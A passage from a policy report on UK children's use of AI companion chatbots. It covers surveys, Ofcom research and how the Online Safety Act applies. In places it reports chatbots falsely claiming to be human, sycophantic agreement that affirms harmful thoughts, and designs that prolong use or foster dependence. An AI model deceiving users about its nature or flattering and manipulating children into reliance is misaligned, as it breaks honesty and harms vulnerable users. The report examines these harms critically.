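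| eSafety, 2026 | 1,950 children aged 10–17, Australia | 78%, an assistant | 8% of all respondents, who had used a companion |
| Bangor University, 2026 | 1,009 teenage users, UK | All | 96%, who had used a listed app as a companion |

The figures range from 8% to 96% mainly because the surveys asked different questions. The Bangor survey listed 31 applications and counted anyone who had used at least one of them as a companion. The Australian survey treated companions as a separate type of product. A teenager who confides in ChatGPT would count in the first survey but might not in the second.

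OnSide's result is the most useful comparison because its wording matches Ofcom's. Its 12% is a share of everyone surveyed, since the 39% who had turned to chatbots for advice, support or companionship and the 61% who had not add up to the whole sample. The equivalent Ofcom figure is therefore 7%, not 9%. OnSide left out children under 11 and included 18-year-olds, which could explain much of the difference. The two results are close enough to suggest that about 10% of children, give or take a few percentage points, use a chatbot for company.

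Estimates of general use vary almost as much between polls. The polling company Survation interviewed 2,087 UK teenagers for the BBC's Teen Summit in October 2026. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) reports that 60% of them currently used generative AI, and that 23% of those users did so daily or almost daily. These frequent users were about 14% of all the teenagers, half the 28% in Ofcom's survey, which included younger children.

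A teenager who uses ChatGPT every evening may not know that it is called generative AI, and asking whether children "currently use" it is a stricter test than asking whether they have used it in the past six months. A single percentage for children's use of AI is therefore hard to interpret without the survey question.

Surveys of children also reveal little about how heavily people use dedicated companion services. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) estimates that UK users make between 46 million and 91 million visits a month to these platforms, about 4% of the world total. Romantic and sexual sites receive 44% of UK visits, compared with 30% globally.

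These are visits by people of all ages, and frequent users can account for many of them. Someone who opens a companion site three times a day makes about 90 visits a month, so roughly half a million such people could produce the lower figure. The average session worldwide lasts only 3.5 minutes. Visitors to the romantic and sexual sites leave sooner and return less often than people who use companions for a mix of purposes. If repeated use leads to dependence, the friend-like services may deserve more attention than the sexual ones.

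### *Artificial Intimacy* and its status

Ofcom lists *Artificial Intimacy* among its research, alongside supporting evidence on how people in the UK use AI companions and what this could mean for online safety. The paper is part of a series of discussion papers on changing uses of AI and the risks that may emerge. Ofcom described the series in its December 2025 explainer on chatbots.

The paper is not binding, so a provider that follows it does not get the legal protection that comes with following a code. Ofcom can use this kind of paper to discuss risks whether or not the Online Safety Act covers them.

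Children of the Digital Age describe the paper's central concern as how an interaction develops. A chatbot can appear attentive, adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance. Each of these may be harmless in a single reply, and a homework helper would be more useful if it remembered which sums a child found hard.

*Children of the Digital Age* illustrates the risk with a child who repeatedly asks a chatbot to settle disagreements with friends. The first time, the chatbot gives sensible advice and the child feels better. When the child comes back after the next argument, the chatbot already has the child's account of the people involved. Eventually the child consults the chatbot instead of talking to the friends. This can happen without any reply containing something a content filter would block.

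In this example, memory spares the child from having to explain the friendship again each time and makes the chatbot more convincing as a confidant. Yet respondents to the government's consultation were less worried about memory than about any other feature they rated, perhaps because its effects appear only over several conversations.

### The claimed benefits

Some of the same features may help people. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a report on young people in the UK, cites early research suggesting that companions could relieve loneliness. Companions cost little, are always available and do not judge the user. The report also cites studies that warn of emotional dependency and distorted ideas about healthy relationships. Both could be true, because a companion could comfort someone at first and later make it harder for them to look for company.

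The chief scientific adviser makes a more definite claim in *Beyond the headlines*, listing some young people's use of AI companions among the good sides of life online. The adviser writes that companions can support wellbeing and emotional regulation, citing Ho and colleagues' 2025 systematic review of romantic AI companions and Guingrich and Graziano's 2025 paper on how people perceive consciousness, human likeness and social health benefits in chatbots.

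This is weak evidence for a claim about children. Research on romantic companions is little help in deciding whether a 10-year-old should have a chatbot friend, and a perceived benefit is not the same as a measured improvement in people's lives. The adviser is much more cautious about the evidence in general, and found significant gaps and no robust long-term data on how digital technologies affect children. The article still argues that these gaps do not mean the government should do nothing.

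For a lonely child, the comparison also depends on the alternative to the chatbot. Internet Matters found that 12% of children who used chatbots did so because they had no one else to speak to, and taking the chatbot away would not change that. But experts consulted for the same report suggested that children who rely on chatbots may be less likely to seek help from trusted adults.

### Do risks build up over a conversation?

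The best direct evidence comes from a 2026 study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism, with support from the UK's AI Security Institute. Children of the Digital Age reports that the researchers held 180 test conversations, each with up to ten prompts, with ten AI systems, three of them dedicated companions. The conversations dealt with antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. The researchers judged whether each of the 1,800 replies challenged, reinforced or intensified the harmful belief.

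About one in 30 replies from the mainstream chatbots received a high-risk rating. These chatbots became more likely to give a potentially harmful reply as a conversation went on. Among them, companions presented greater risks than general assistants. The harmful replies tended to reinforce unfounded conspiracy theories and seldom directly encouraged violence.

People usually get more than one reply from a chatbot, so the risk per conversation can be higher than one in 30. If each reply carried that risk independently, about 29% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one high-risk reply. The true share could be lower, because bad replies probably cluster in the same conversations. Still, a safety test based on single questions can make a chatbot seem safer than it is in use.

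The study supports part of Ofcom's argument, namely that a chatbot's behaviour can get worse as a conversation continues. It has three limits as evidence about companions and children:

- The researchers wrote the prompts, so the results show how the systems respond to a determined tester. If the later prompts were also more provocative, length alone may not explain the change.
- Ten prompts make a short conversation compared with months of daily contact, and the study does not show whether the risk keeps rising or levels off.
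- The tests concerned extremist beliefs. A chatbot could handle those well and still encourage a child to depend on it.

The study also did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, though separate experiments suggest that they might. *AI Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, published in October 2026, reported two experiments in which 14,779 UK adults talked to an AI system for about seven minutes on average. The researchers compared people who talked to a persuasive AI with a control group and recorded real decisions, such as whether to sign a petition and how to divide a charitable donation.

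A comparison with a control group is much stronger evidence of cause than a survey, and seven minutes is very short next to a long relationship with a companion. But the participants were adults, the subject was politics, and the AI was trying to persuade them. A companion may not be trying to persuade a child, though it might still influence them. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a 2026 review by Kunst and colleagues, describes how repeated exposure to extreme ideas, encouragement and a wish to belong could work together. For example, a chatbot might repeatedly tell a rejected teenager that other people are to blame, simply to be agreeable.

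### Do companions make children lonelier or dependent?

This claim has the weakest evidence, both for and against. The most relevant UK study is the Emotional AI Lab's survey of 1,009 teenage users. Its researchers concluded that, for most users, companions did not appear to be replacing friendships or causing widespread harm. Teenagers used them mainly for advice or entertainment, or out of curiosity. A significant minority confided in them about serious matters, and a small group used them much more intensely, according to Bangor University.

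These results are evidence against companions harming the typical teenager who uses them, but they do not show that companions are safe for everyone. If a serious harm affected one user in 1,000, a survey of this size would include one affected user on average, and more than a third of such surveys would include none. With millions of young users, a harm that rare could still affect thousands.

A single survey also cannot show whether the vulnerability or the chatbot use came first. Internet Matters found that 50% of vulnerable children who used chatbots felt they were talking to a friend, against 35% of all child users. Chatbots might make children more vulnerable, but it is just as plausible that vulnerable children are more drawn to chatbots. The children who said they had no one else to talk to were giving loneliness as a reason for using them. It may well work in both directions, with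 a lonely child turning to a chatbot and then making less effort to meet people.

Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same children for a year or more and checking whether heavy use comes before or after a loss of friendships. An experiment could go further by giving some users a companion with long-term memory and others the same companion without it. Such an experiment would be hard to justify ethically with children, because it would test whether a feature harms them, so most experimental evidence will probably keep coming from adults.

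Officials in the US state of Virginia reached a similar view of the evidence. The Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found documented emotional and relational harms among adults and minors. It described these harms as correlated with chatbots and found limited scientific evidence on minors. The documented cases generally involved people who had turned to chatbots for romance, intimacy or mental health support.

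The Virginia report also concluded that the distinction between AI companions and other chatbots was not meaningful for policy. The British figures largely support this, since Ofcom found that adults seek comfort from general tools and that children use the same services for help with sums and for company. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's results are evidence against it, because dedicated companions did worse than assistants. Product design therefore seems to matter, but rules that applied only to products sold as companions would miss many of the conversations that worry Ofcom.

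### Safeguards for long conversations

If the risk lies in how a conversation develops, blocking certain words or topics will not deal with it. Children of the Digital Age argued that developers should test extended conversations as well as individual replies, and check whether a chatbot recognises repeated requests for emotional reassurance and encourages the user to seek support from other people.

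The 180 conversations in the extremism study show that such testing is practical up to a point. Testing for dependence would be harder, because a tester would have to simulate weeks of contact, with the memory switched on, to see whether a companion discourages a child from seeing friends. There is also no agreed point at which reassurance becomes excessive. A frightened child whose parent is seriously ill may need to ask the same question many times.

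A prompt to talk to someone else could help a child who has a parent or teacher to turn to, but a child who has already said there is nobody may take it as another rejection. A better response might name a helpline or help the child work out whom to approach. Surveys of chatbot use do not measure whether children act on such suggestions.

Schools face a more ordinary version of the problem. A teacher may approve a chatbot for vocabulary practice, and a pupil may then use the same account at home for role-play or personal advice. Children of the Digital Age suggests that schools check whether they can restrict those features before recommending the service, and tell families which uses they have approved. Since 53% of child users turn to chatbots for schoolwork, many children could first encounter one through a school's recommendation.

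## Which of these risks the Act's duties reach

The Online Safety Act places some duties on Ofcom and others on the companies that provide online services. Ofcom surveyed children and wrote *Artificial Intimacy* as part of its own work. A companion provider must act on a risk described in the survey or in *Artificial Intimacy* only if one of the companies' duties covers both its service and that risk.

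### Ofcom's own duties

Ofcom has had a duty to research and promote media literacy since its creation in 2003. Its *Children's Media Literacy Report 2024* (2024) defines media literacy as people's ability to use, understand and create media and communications in a variety of contexts. The Online Safety Act added a narrower duty to make the public more aware of how people can protect themselves and others on regulated services. The older duty matters more for companions because it does not depend on a service being regulated. Ofcom can research a one-to-one companion and publish advice about it for parents even if it has no power over the provider.

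Section 63 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* also requires Ofcom to review content harmful to children on user-to-user and search services, assessing how common it is and how severely it harms children in the UK. Ofcom must publish a report at least every three years that advises whether to change the Act's lists of harmful content. Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), the first under this duty, came out on 22 October, four days before the legal deadline.

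Ofcom found no significant change in the proportion of children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the child safety duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). It also found no new evidence that the severity of the effects had changed. The proportion could miss heavier exposure among a few children, because it counts a child who saw one self-harm video the same as a child who saw them every night.

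EconoTimes mentions no findings on chatbots, and the review required by section 63 would leave out much of what matters about companions. The review covers only content on regulated user-to-user services and search content, not what a one-to-one companion writes to a child or how attached the child becomes.

Ofcom did recommend one change that could affect some chatbots. It wants the Act's list of "priority" harmful content to include content that stigmatises body types and content that promotes depression, hopelessness and despair. Priority content is lawful material from which companies must protect children, so posting it would not become a crime. Baker (2026), a digital rights campaigner, was therefore wrong to write that Ofcom wanted to make depression content a "priority offence". Pinsent Masons' *Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the Secretary of State would first have to decide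 that such content presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children, so the recommendation does not yet change anything for providers.

Ofcom must also write codes of practice and guidance for the companies. Its *Guidance on content harmful to children* gives providers examples of what does and does not count as harmful. Before changing a code significantly, Ofcom must consult people who represent children, people who have suffered harm and the Information Commissioner, among others. The draft then goes to the Secretary of State and to Parliament, where either House has 40 days to reject it. The Secretary of State can order changes for limited reasons, such as public safety, but cannot order Ofcom to recommend a particular measure, such as a limit on companions' memory.

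### What a survey finding can do in law

Ofcom found that 9% of child chatbot users turn to chatbots for company. This finding can have legal effects through documents that the Act requires companies to use, but it does not impose a duty by itself.

The Act's duties reach these risks most directly through Ofcom's *Children's Register of Risks*, which collects evidence on how services expose children to harm. It has chapters on kinds of content, such as bullying and depression, and one on features that affect how much time children spend on services. Ofcom also publishes risk profiles, which list the risks associated with particular kinds of service. Providers must take the relevant profile into account in their own risk assessments and update those assessments if Ofcom changes the profile significantly. Ofcom plans to publish a revised register by January 2027, and its chatbot research could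 inform that version.

The survey could also make it harder for a provider to deny that children use its service. One of the Act's tests is whether a service is "of a kind likely to attract" a significant number of children. Since 81% of online children have recently used a chatbot, a company with a general chatbot would struggle to argue that its product does not meet this test. The survey would be weaker evidence against a dedicated companion app, because the 81% figure covers chatbots of every sort.

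Ofcom can use the findings to support a new measure in a code and to decide which companies to question or investigate. But it can recommend measures only for duties that already exist. One-to-one companions are outside Part 3 no matter how many children rely on them.

### What a covered provider has to do

A company that runs a platform of user-made characters provides a user-to-user service. Part 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets out its duties, which it meets in roughly the following order. Search services have similar duties, with some important differences.

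#### The illegal content risk assessment

Every user-to-user and search service must do an illegal content risk assessment, even if it admits only adults. The company considers each kind of priority illegal content separately, such as terrorism or child sexual abuse material, and then considers other illegal content. It looks at who uses the service, which functions increase the risk and how the business model affects that risk. On a character platform, the relevant functions would include the tools for making a character and the search box other people use to find it.

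The company must also assess the risk that people use the service to commit or facilitate a priority offence. Because this part of the duty refers to the use of the service, not to content, it could support an argument that the platform has to consider a chatbot that helps someone plan an attack, even when no other user sees the replies. The duty on search services covers only the risk of encountering illegal search content.

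#### The children's access assessment

Next, the company works out whether children are likely to use the service. It may only conclude that children cannot get in if it uses age verification or age estimation that they cannot normally get past. Olunrewaju reports in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* that most companion services set a minimum age of 13 in their terms and mainly rely on the age that users declare at sign-up. These services therefore cannot rule out children of any age.

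If children can access a service, the next test is whether a significant number of them use it or whether it is of a kind likely to attract them. A number can be significant because it is a large share of the service's UK users, so a small app can still meet the test. Actual use must be judged on evidence about who the users are, regardless of the company's intended audience.

If a company skips its first assessment, the Act treats its service as likely to be accessed by children until it completes one. A company that finds children are not likely to access its service must repeat the assessment at least once a year. It must also do so if its age checks start to fail or many more children begin using the service.

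#### The children's risk assessment

A company whose service children are likely to use has three months to complete a children's risk assessment, according to Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026). It must consider different age groups separately, since a conversation that suits a 17-year-old may not suit a nine-year-old.

Much of the assessment is about content, and the Act sorts harmful content into three tiers with different duties. The kinds of content in the table follow a March presentation by Lazarus (2026), and the duties come from sections 12, 13, 29 and 30 of the Act.

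| Tier | What it covers | User-to-user service | Search service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary priority content | Pornography, and content on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Prevent children of any age from encountering it | Minimise the risk of any child encountering it |
| Priority content | Violence, hate and abuse, bullying, harmful substances, dangerous stunts | Protect the age groups that the provider judges to be at risk | Minimise the risk for those age groups |
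| Non-designated content | Anything else that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children | As for priority content, but only for kinds the provider has identified | As for priority content, but only for kinds the provider has identified |

Age checks can be compulsory only for top-tier content on user-to-user services. Even there, a provider that bans the content for all users does not have to check ages to keep children from it, though it must still have systems that prevent them from encountering it. The UK government's *Online Safety Act* page slightly overstates the duty for the middle tier. It says platforms must prevent children from accessing bullying and hateful content, but the duty is to protect the age groups at risk.

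Only the bottom tier, non-designated content, could cover a harm that Parliament did not anticipate. A user-to-user provider that finds such content must tell Ofcom what it is and how common it is on the service, which could give Ofcom early information about new problems with chatbots. But the protective duties cover only the kinds of non-designated content that the provider has identified, so a provider that does not look hard has less to do unless Ofcom challenges its assessment as inadequate.

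Besides assessing content, the company must identify functions that put children at higher risk and consider features that affect how much children use the service. The Act's example is a feature that plays content automatically. On a companion platform, unprompted messages from a character would be an obvious equivalent.

#### Protective measures

The company must then take proportionate steps to reduce the risks it has found, such as redesigning functions and algorithms, moderating content, limiting access, and supporting users. Under the Act, what is proportionate depends on how serious the risks are and on the company's size and capacity, so Ofcom can expect more from Meta than from two developers with a new app.

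When choosing its measures, the company must also have particular regard to users' freedom of expression and to privacy law. This duty is harder to meet for companions than for public posts, because noticing that a child has become dependent might require analysing months of private conversation, which is intrusive.

#### Reports, complaints and later changes

Children and their parents must be able to report harmful content easily, and the complaints system must be easy for children to use. It must accept complaints about particular content and complaints that the company is failing in its child safety duties. A father who finds a disturbing character in his son's account can therefore complain about the character, or about the platform's failure to keep it from children. The company must take appropriate action, but the Act does not require it to send him a report on his son's chats.

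Before making any significant change to the design or operation of the service, the company has to assess how the change would affect the risks. Giving every character a long-term memory would probably count as a significant change, and so might replacing the underlying model with one much more willing to play romantic roles, but changing the colour scheme would not. Companies alter chatbots often, sometimes without any visible change to the product, so it will be difficult to judge when a series of small updates becomes significant.

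### The risks on three kinds of service

The table below shows how these duties apply to the main risks in the debate about children and AI companions. The one-to-one companion in the table does not search the web or let users share anything with each other. Sexual content has two rows because the Act treats text differently.

| Risk to a child | Platform of user-made characters | Assistant with web search | One-to-one companion |
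|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images, video or audio | Covered | Covered if it can generate or find them | Covered if it can generate them |
| Erotic text | Rarely covered | Rarely covered | Not covered |
| Encouragement of suicide or self-harm | Covered if shared; private replies disputed | Covered only in search answers | Not covered |
| Bad advice | Covered only if illegal or in one of the tiers | The same, and only in search answers | Not covered |
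| Emotional dependence | Disputed | Doubtful | Not covered |
| Design that prolongs use | Provider must assess it; duty to reduce it disputed | The same, but only for the search function | Not covered |
| False claims to be human | Not covered as such | Not covered as such | Not covered |
| Disclosure of private information | Mainly data protection law | Mainly data protection law | Data protection law |

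**Sexual content.** Sexual images are the only risk for which all three kinds of service can have duties, because Part 5 applies to private exchanges. Part 5 excludes text, so only Part 3 can cover written erotic role-play, and it rarely does.

**Encouragement of self-harm.** Suicide and self-harm content is in the top tier, so a character platform has to keep it from children. The duty clearly applies when a user writes a character whose description urges people to hurt themselves. The dispute over private replies matters most for this risk, because an otherwise harmless character could encourage self-harm in a chat that nobody else sees. An assistant has a weaker duty to minimise the risk, which covers only its search answers.

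**Bad advice.** Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025) reports that 23% of children who use chatbots have asked them for advice. The Act has no general category for bad advice. A covered service would have duties if a chatbot told a child to starve herself or take a dangerous substance, since the tiers include both subjects. Telling a child to stop speaking to her only friend could do a lot of harm but would probably fit none of the tiers. Olunrewaju also warns that sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users, can lead a model to affirm harmful thoughts. Such agreement is hard to classify because the harmful idea may have come from the child.

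The Act comes closest to addressing the worry about companions when it deals with design that prolongs use, because it expressly requires providers to assess features that affect how much children use a service. For an assistant, however, the duty covers only the design, operation and use of the search engine. Asking another question whenever a child tries to leave is a conversational feature, and the company could argue that it has nothing to do with search.

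**False claims to be human.** Like the Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI, chatbots on Nastia and Kindroid claimed to be human when Phillips asked. The Nastia chatbot described itself as "fully flesh and blood", and the Kindroid one answered that it was human, "mostly". Pi replied that it was an AI. These were single exchanges with an adult academic, so they show that chatbots make such claims, but not how often or whether a child would believe them.

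Part 3 contains no duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine. A chatbot's false claim to be human could be relevant to a provider's risk assessment if it made a child more likely to act on harmful content, but the claim alone does not fall into any of the named categories. Consumer law restricts misleading commercial practices, so it might fill part of this gap. It would fit best where the false claim persuaded someone to pay, and less well where a child talked to a free character that was obviously playing a role.

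**Disclosure of private information.** The Online Safety Act's privacy duty covers how companies choose and apply safety measures. It does not stop a companion from asking a child about her parents' divorce. Data protection law does more, and it applies to all three kinds of service. In a legal analysis, the children's charity 5Rights Foundation (2024) describes the UK's children's data protection code as trying to limit from the outset how companies process children's data.

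The risk continues after the conversation ends. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States in mid-October 2026, and Phillips warns that someone could buy or license its large collection of conversations with users, some of them very young. Even excellent content moderation would not have prevented this problem.

The Act gives adults less protection than the table suggests it gives children. A covered provider's duties to adults mostly concern illegal content. Category 1 services, which have extra duties, must also give adults ways to see less of certain lawful content, including content that encourages suicide or eating disorders. Neither duty helps an adult who becomes dependent on a companion unless illegal content or this kind of lawful content is involved.

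### From homework to daily reliance: an example

A hypothetical 14-year-old girl starts using a general assistant for maths in September. It sometimes searches the web, and it remembers earlier conversations. In October she asks it why a friend has stopped sitting with her at lunch. It gives a kind, sensible answer and suggests that she ask the friend.

She returns the next evening to report what happened. By November she talks to the assistant for an hour and a half every night, mostly about school and her parents' arguments, and it remembers everyone's names. Twice it suggests speaking to a teacher, but she says she would rather not. In December she gives up drama club, sleeps badly and tells her mother that nobody else understands her. None of the assistant's messages are false, sexual, cruel or illegal.

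The assistant is a search service on Ofcom's reading, so its provider should already have done the illegal content and children's assessments. The provider would not necessarily have anything to record about these conversations in either assessment, because they contain no illegal content and nothing in the top two tiers of content harmful to children. To use the bottom tier, someone would have to describe "reassuring replies" as a kind of content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children, and most reassuring replies do not present that risk. These replies are also outside the definition of search content, because the assistant wrote them without searching.

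The provider must assess features of its search service that affect how much children use it, and her use has risen from a few minutes of maths to more than ten hours a week. But she came back because of the memory and the friendly manner, and the provider could reasonably argue that neither is part of the search engine. It could have argued the same when it introduced the memory and had to decide whether this was a significant change to the search service.

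Her mother could try to complain, but the form would require her to identify illegal or harmful search content, and she would have none. She could say that the company was failing in its wider child safety duties. The company would have to deal with her complaint, but would probably answer that no duty applied.

If the girl had instead become attached to a supportive older brother character that another user created on a platform of user-made characters, the character's profile would be user-generated content, though there would be nothing wrong with it. The duties here cover the whole user-to-user service, so the company must consider memory, notifications and unprompted messages when it assesses how much children use the platform. If it recognised that these features could lead some children to withdraw from other people, it might have to reduce that risk. Her case would then depend on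 how widely Ofcom and the courts interpret the design duties.

The company behind a one-to-one companion would have had no Part 3 duties between September and December, so it would not have had to check whether children used the app. The girl's experience could be the same in all three cases.

The example is deliberately simplified. A real conversation of that length would probably include a remark that the provider ought to notice, such as a hint of self-harm, and the duties on content might then apply. The chatbot also may not have caused her withdrawal. She may have left drama club because of the friend and talked to the chatbot because she was already unhappy.

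### Can a law about content deal with a relationship?

Some critics say the Act's duties cannot reach dependence because dependence, unlike a post, is not a single item that a moderator can categorise and remove. It comes from repetition, memory, the child's own circumstances and what the child has stopped doing elsewhere. Even if a company deleted every harmful reply, the girl in the example would have the same conversations.

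The law tends to start from content. Olunrewaju groups the UK with Australia, California and New York as places that generally protect users by regulating specific categories of generated content. The IEEE practice on emulated empathy starts from design instead, and it addresses the girl's case directly. The person who chaired the group that wrote the practice recommends it to regulators in a Tech Policy Press article, so the recommendation is not neutral.

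The reply is that the Online Safety Act already contains duties on design. Section 1 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* refers to harmful "content and activity", and the 5Rights Foundation analysis emphasises the attention that risk assessments must give to features and functions. The detailed wording of Part 3 gives this reply some force:

- A provider must assess how features that affect children's use of the service also affect their risk of harm. This part of the assessment does not mention harmful content.
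- It must then assess the nature and severity of the harm that could result.
- It must take proportionate measures to reduce the risks it has identified. A separate duty deals with the impact of harmful content, which suggests that Parliament meant the duty on risks to do something more.

Under section 13, the duties to keep harmful content away from children, and those covering the related terms of service, apply only where the nature of the content creates the risk. The general duty to reduce the risks identified in the assessment does not have this limit.

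Ofcom's *The causes and impacts of online harms to children* also shows that the Act can deal with cumulative harm. Ofcom treats depression and body stigma content as non-designated content particularly because of its effect in high volumes. Hundreds of gloomy videos can do considerable harm even if a single one may do little. The same reasoning might apply to a companion character that agreed every night that a teenager's life was hopeless, at least on a platform whose replies the Act covers. It would not apply to the kind and sensible assistant, because its replies are not a harmful kind of content, however many there are.

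There are good arguments for a narrower reading. The other parts of the children's assessment are mostly about harmful content, and the risk profiles that providers must use are expressly about harm from such content. On this reading, Parliament mentioned autoplay because it leads children to a greater number of harmful videos, and a feature that only encourages harmless conversation creates no risk the Act recognises. Winston Taylor also reads Part 3 narrowly.

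The wider reading seems to fit the words of the general duty better, and the narrower one fits the rest of Part 3. Ofcom has not brought a case that would settle which is correct. A provider of a character platform would be unwise to ignore dependence in its risk assessment, since the Act explicitly requires it to consider features that affect use. It is much less certain whether the provider then has to change those features.

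Even if the wider reading is right, the codes of practice could limit its effect. Following a code gives a company legal protection on its safety duties but not on its risk assessments. If the code had no measure for dependence, a company could therefore record in its assessment that its characters encourage dependence, adopt every measure in the code, and do nothing further about it.

Similarly, Ofcom has already named advertising-based business models as a source of risk to children without putting any related measure in its code, according to the children's commissioner for England. Companies can therefore count as complying without acting on the risk that advertisements will show children body stigma content, as Pinsent Masons explains.

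## What Ofcom and the government have said they will do next

Neither the November survey nor *Artificial Intimacy* requires companion providers to do anything new. Ofcom's next steps on chatbots, described in several documents, range from commitments with dates to expressions of general interest. The government has announced larger changes, but most depend on regulations that ministers had apparently not laid before Parliament by early December 2026.

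### Ofcom's tests with fictional teenagers

Ofcom is testing how chatbots respond to users of different ages. Its *Transparency notice* (2026), published on 22 June, names four of the services: ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie, an app for chatting to AI characters. Researchers open accounts as fictional users, some aged 13 to 17 and some adult, on devices that Ofcom manages. They follow a set protocol and record how users sign up, how the chatbot engages with them, what it answers and which safety controls it offers.

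Ofcom can use both kinds of account to check whether a chatbot treats a user whose stated age is 14 differently from an adult, for example by refusing sexual role-play only to the teenager. The researchers will not interact with other users, so they will mostly record private replies from chatbots. Lawyers disagree about whether the Online Safety Act covers many of those replies, but Ofcom can publish its findings without settling the question.

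Ofcom will learn less about dependence from the tests, because a researcher playing a lonely teenager can record a chatbot's messages begging the user to stay but cannot become attached to it. The notice does not specify how long the conversations will last, and some of the risks appear only after many exchanges. The youngest fictional users are 13, whereas Ofcom's survey included eight-year-olds.

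Ofcom expects to finish by the end of 2026 and has said it will publish the findings shortly afterwards. The findings may come too late for the revised *Children's Register of Risks*, which Ofcom plans to publish by January 2027.

This is research, so it cannot itself result in a fine. But if a chatbot covered by the Act gave self-harm content to a fictional 13-year-old, Ofcom would have good reason to demand information from the provider or open an investigation.

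### Supervision, enforcement and requests for more power

Ofcom can also press companies without opening a case. According to its *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children*, it asked a group of platforms to consider children's safety before new features reached children, and to use highly effective age assurance to enforce their own minimum ages, often 13. Every company it wrote to agreed to go beyond the Act's requirements in some way.

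This approach can work faster than a code, and Ofcom could write a similar letter to companion providers, asking them to test a new memory feature before releasing it. But Ofcom cannot fine a company for breaking a promise that goes beyond the company's legal duties. Ofcom also told the platforms that "Safety by design is not optional" and is the law in the UK. That is broadly true for services with Part 3 duties, but a one-to-one companion with no search function has no such duties.

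In October Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that when Ofcom reached the limits of the Act, it would ask what else it could do, "potentially" including asking the government for more powers. He was speaking about online safety in general. In its December 2025 explainer, Ofcom had already said it was supporting the government in considering possible changes, and that it "keeps a close eye" on how people use AI. Neither statement commits Ofcom to a particular proposal, including a request for a power over companions.

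Cheshire's evidence also suggests that Ofcom may be slow to test the Act's uncertain provisions on companions. He said that Meta had sued Ofcom three times, that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week as one of two people facing 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X, and that Ofcom would not take "stupid risk profiles" on key legal cases. Arguing that a chatbot's friendly manner breaches the duty to reduce risks to children would carry considerable legal risk, much more than a case about missing age checks.

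Staffing is also a limit. Cheshire told the MPs that Ofcom needed more resources for online safety, particularly for the ban on social media for under-16s. Ofcom was finishing a review of its online safety structures, measures and resources. He wanted to discuss it with the Secretary of State before giving the committee details. Unless Ofcom gets more resources, work on companions will compete for them with the ban, which affects far more children.

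### The code amendments of 16 November

Eight days before it published the chatbot survey, Ofcom sent the Secretary of State a large set of changes to its codes of practice. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists amendments to four codes, covering illegal content and the protection of children on user-to-user and search services. There is also a new code on "proactive technologies" for user-to-user services. Its subtitle refers to unknown content, meaning material that nobody has identified before. Software that only compares uploads with a list of known illegal images would miss it.

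None of the five titles mentions chatbots. The codes could still affect a platform of user-made characters, for instance if someone uploads an illegal picture as a character's portrait. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) on the same package includes measures such as matching uploads against known terrorist material, imposing sanctions on users and using age assurance. These measures are much more relevant to the parts of a companion platform that resemble social media than to a conversation in which a character slowly persuades a child to confide in nobody else.

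However they are worded, the amendments cannot help a child who uses a one-to-one companion that has no web search, because Part 3 places no duties on that service.

The changes are also not yet in force. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced that sites and apps "must" introduce more robust measures, but the drafts still have to go through Parliament. The first children's code came into force three months after it was submitted. At that pace, the new measures would apply from about mid-February 2027, or slightly later if Parliament's Christmas break delays them.

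### What the first regulations will cover

Ministers already have powers to make the larger changes, which include imposing illegal content duties on chatbots currently outside the Act, keeping children away from sexualised chatbots and requiring breaks. To use these powers, they must first lay regulations before Parliament.

The June version of the UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026) promised the first set of regulations before the end of the year, to take effect in spring 2027. On the morning of the announcement, *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Starmer was expected to include curbs on chatbots. But the fact sheet covers social media, livestreaming and contact from strangers, and does not mention chatbots. This fits the government's later statement that the first regulations would deal with social media.

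Some of those rules could still affect a companion platform. If it lets users talk to each other in group chats, the restrictions on contact with strangers might apply there. A private chat with an AI character would presumably not count, even if a stranger had created the character. A platform with a public feed might also have to work out whether it counts as social media. The government plans to follow Australia's model, which includes services such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and it does not intend to include messaging services such as WhatsApp.

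Ofcom will also set out ways for users to prove that they are over 16. Its existing list of age checks is for proving that someone is over 18, and some of its methods, such as credit card checks, would wrongly exclude most 16-year-olds. The existing list will still be more useful to companion providers than the new one, because the government plans to use 18 as the age limit for sexualised chatbots, sexual features and mandatory breaks.

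The fact sheet suggests that many adults will not need a new age check on social media, because an account that has been open for more than 16 years is evidence of age. That will rarely help companion apps, since even Replika launched only in 2017. Google might be able to use the age of someone's Google account when they open Gemini, but the account would have to be at least 18 years old to prove that its owner was an adult.

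### The timetable

The table separates legal requirements from plans and estimates. In June, before Burnham replaced Starmer, the UK government gave the dates for the first regulations and the social media restrictions.

| When | Step | Status | Effect on AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | Ministers lay the first regulations on children's access | Government plan | Probably limited to social features |
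| By the end of 2026 | Ministers report on progress towards rules on illegal AI-generated content | Required by law, unless they put forward draft regulations first | None directly |
| By the end of 2026 | Ofcom updates the public on its X investigation | Ofcom's aim | None directly |
| Early 2027 | Ofcom publishes its chatbot test findings | Commitment, with an expected date | Evidence for later action |
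| By January 2027 | Ofcom revises its *Children's Register of Risks* | Ofcom's plan | May affect risk assessments on covered services |
| About February 2027 | Amended codes come into force | Estimate | Covered services only |
| Spring 2027 | Social media restrictions take effect | Government plan | Probably limited to social features |
| By July 2027 | Ministers make further regulations | Government plan | Could include the chatbot restrictions |
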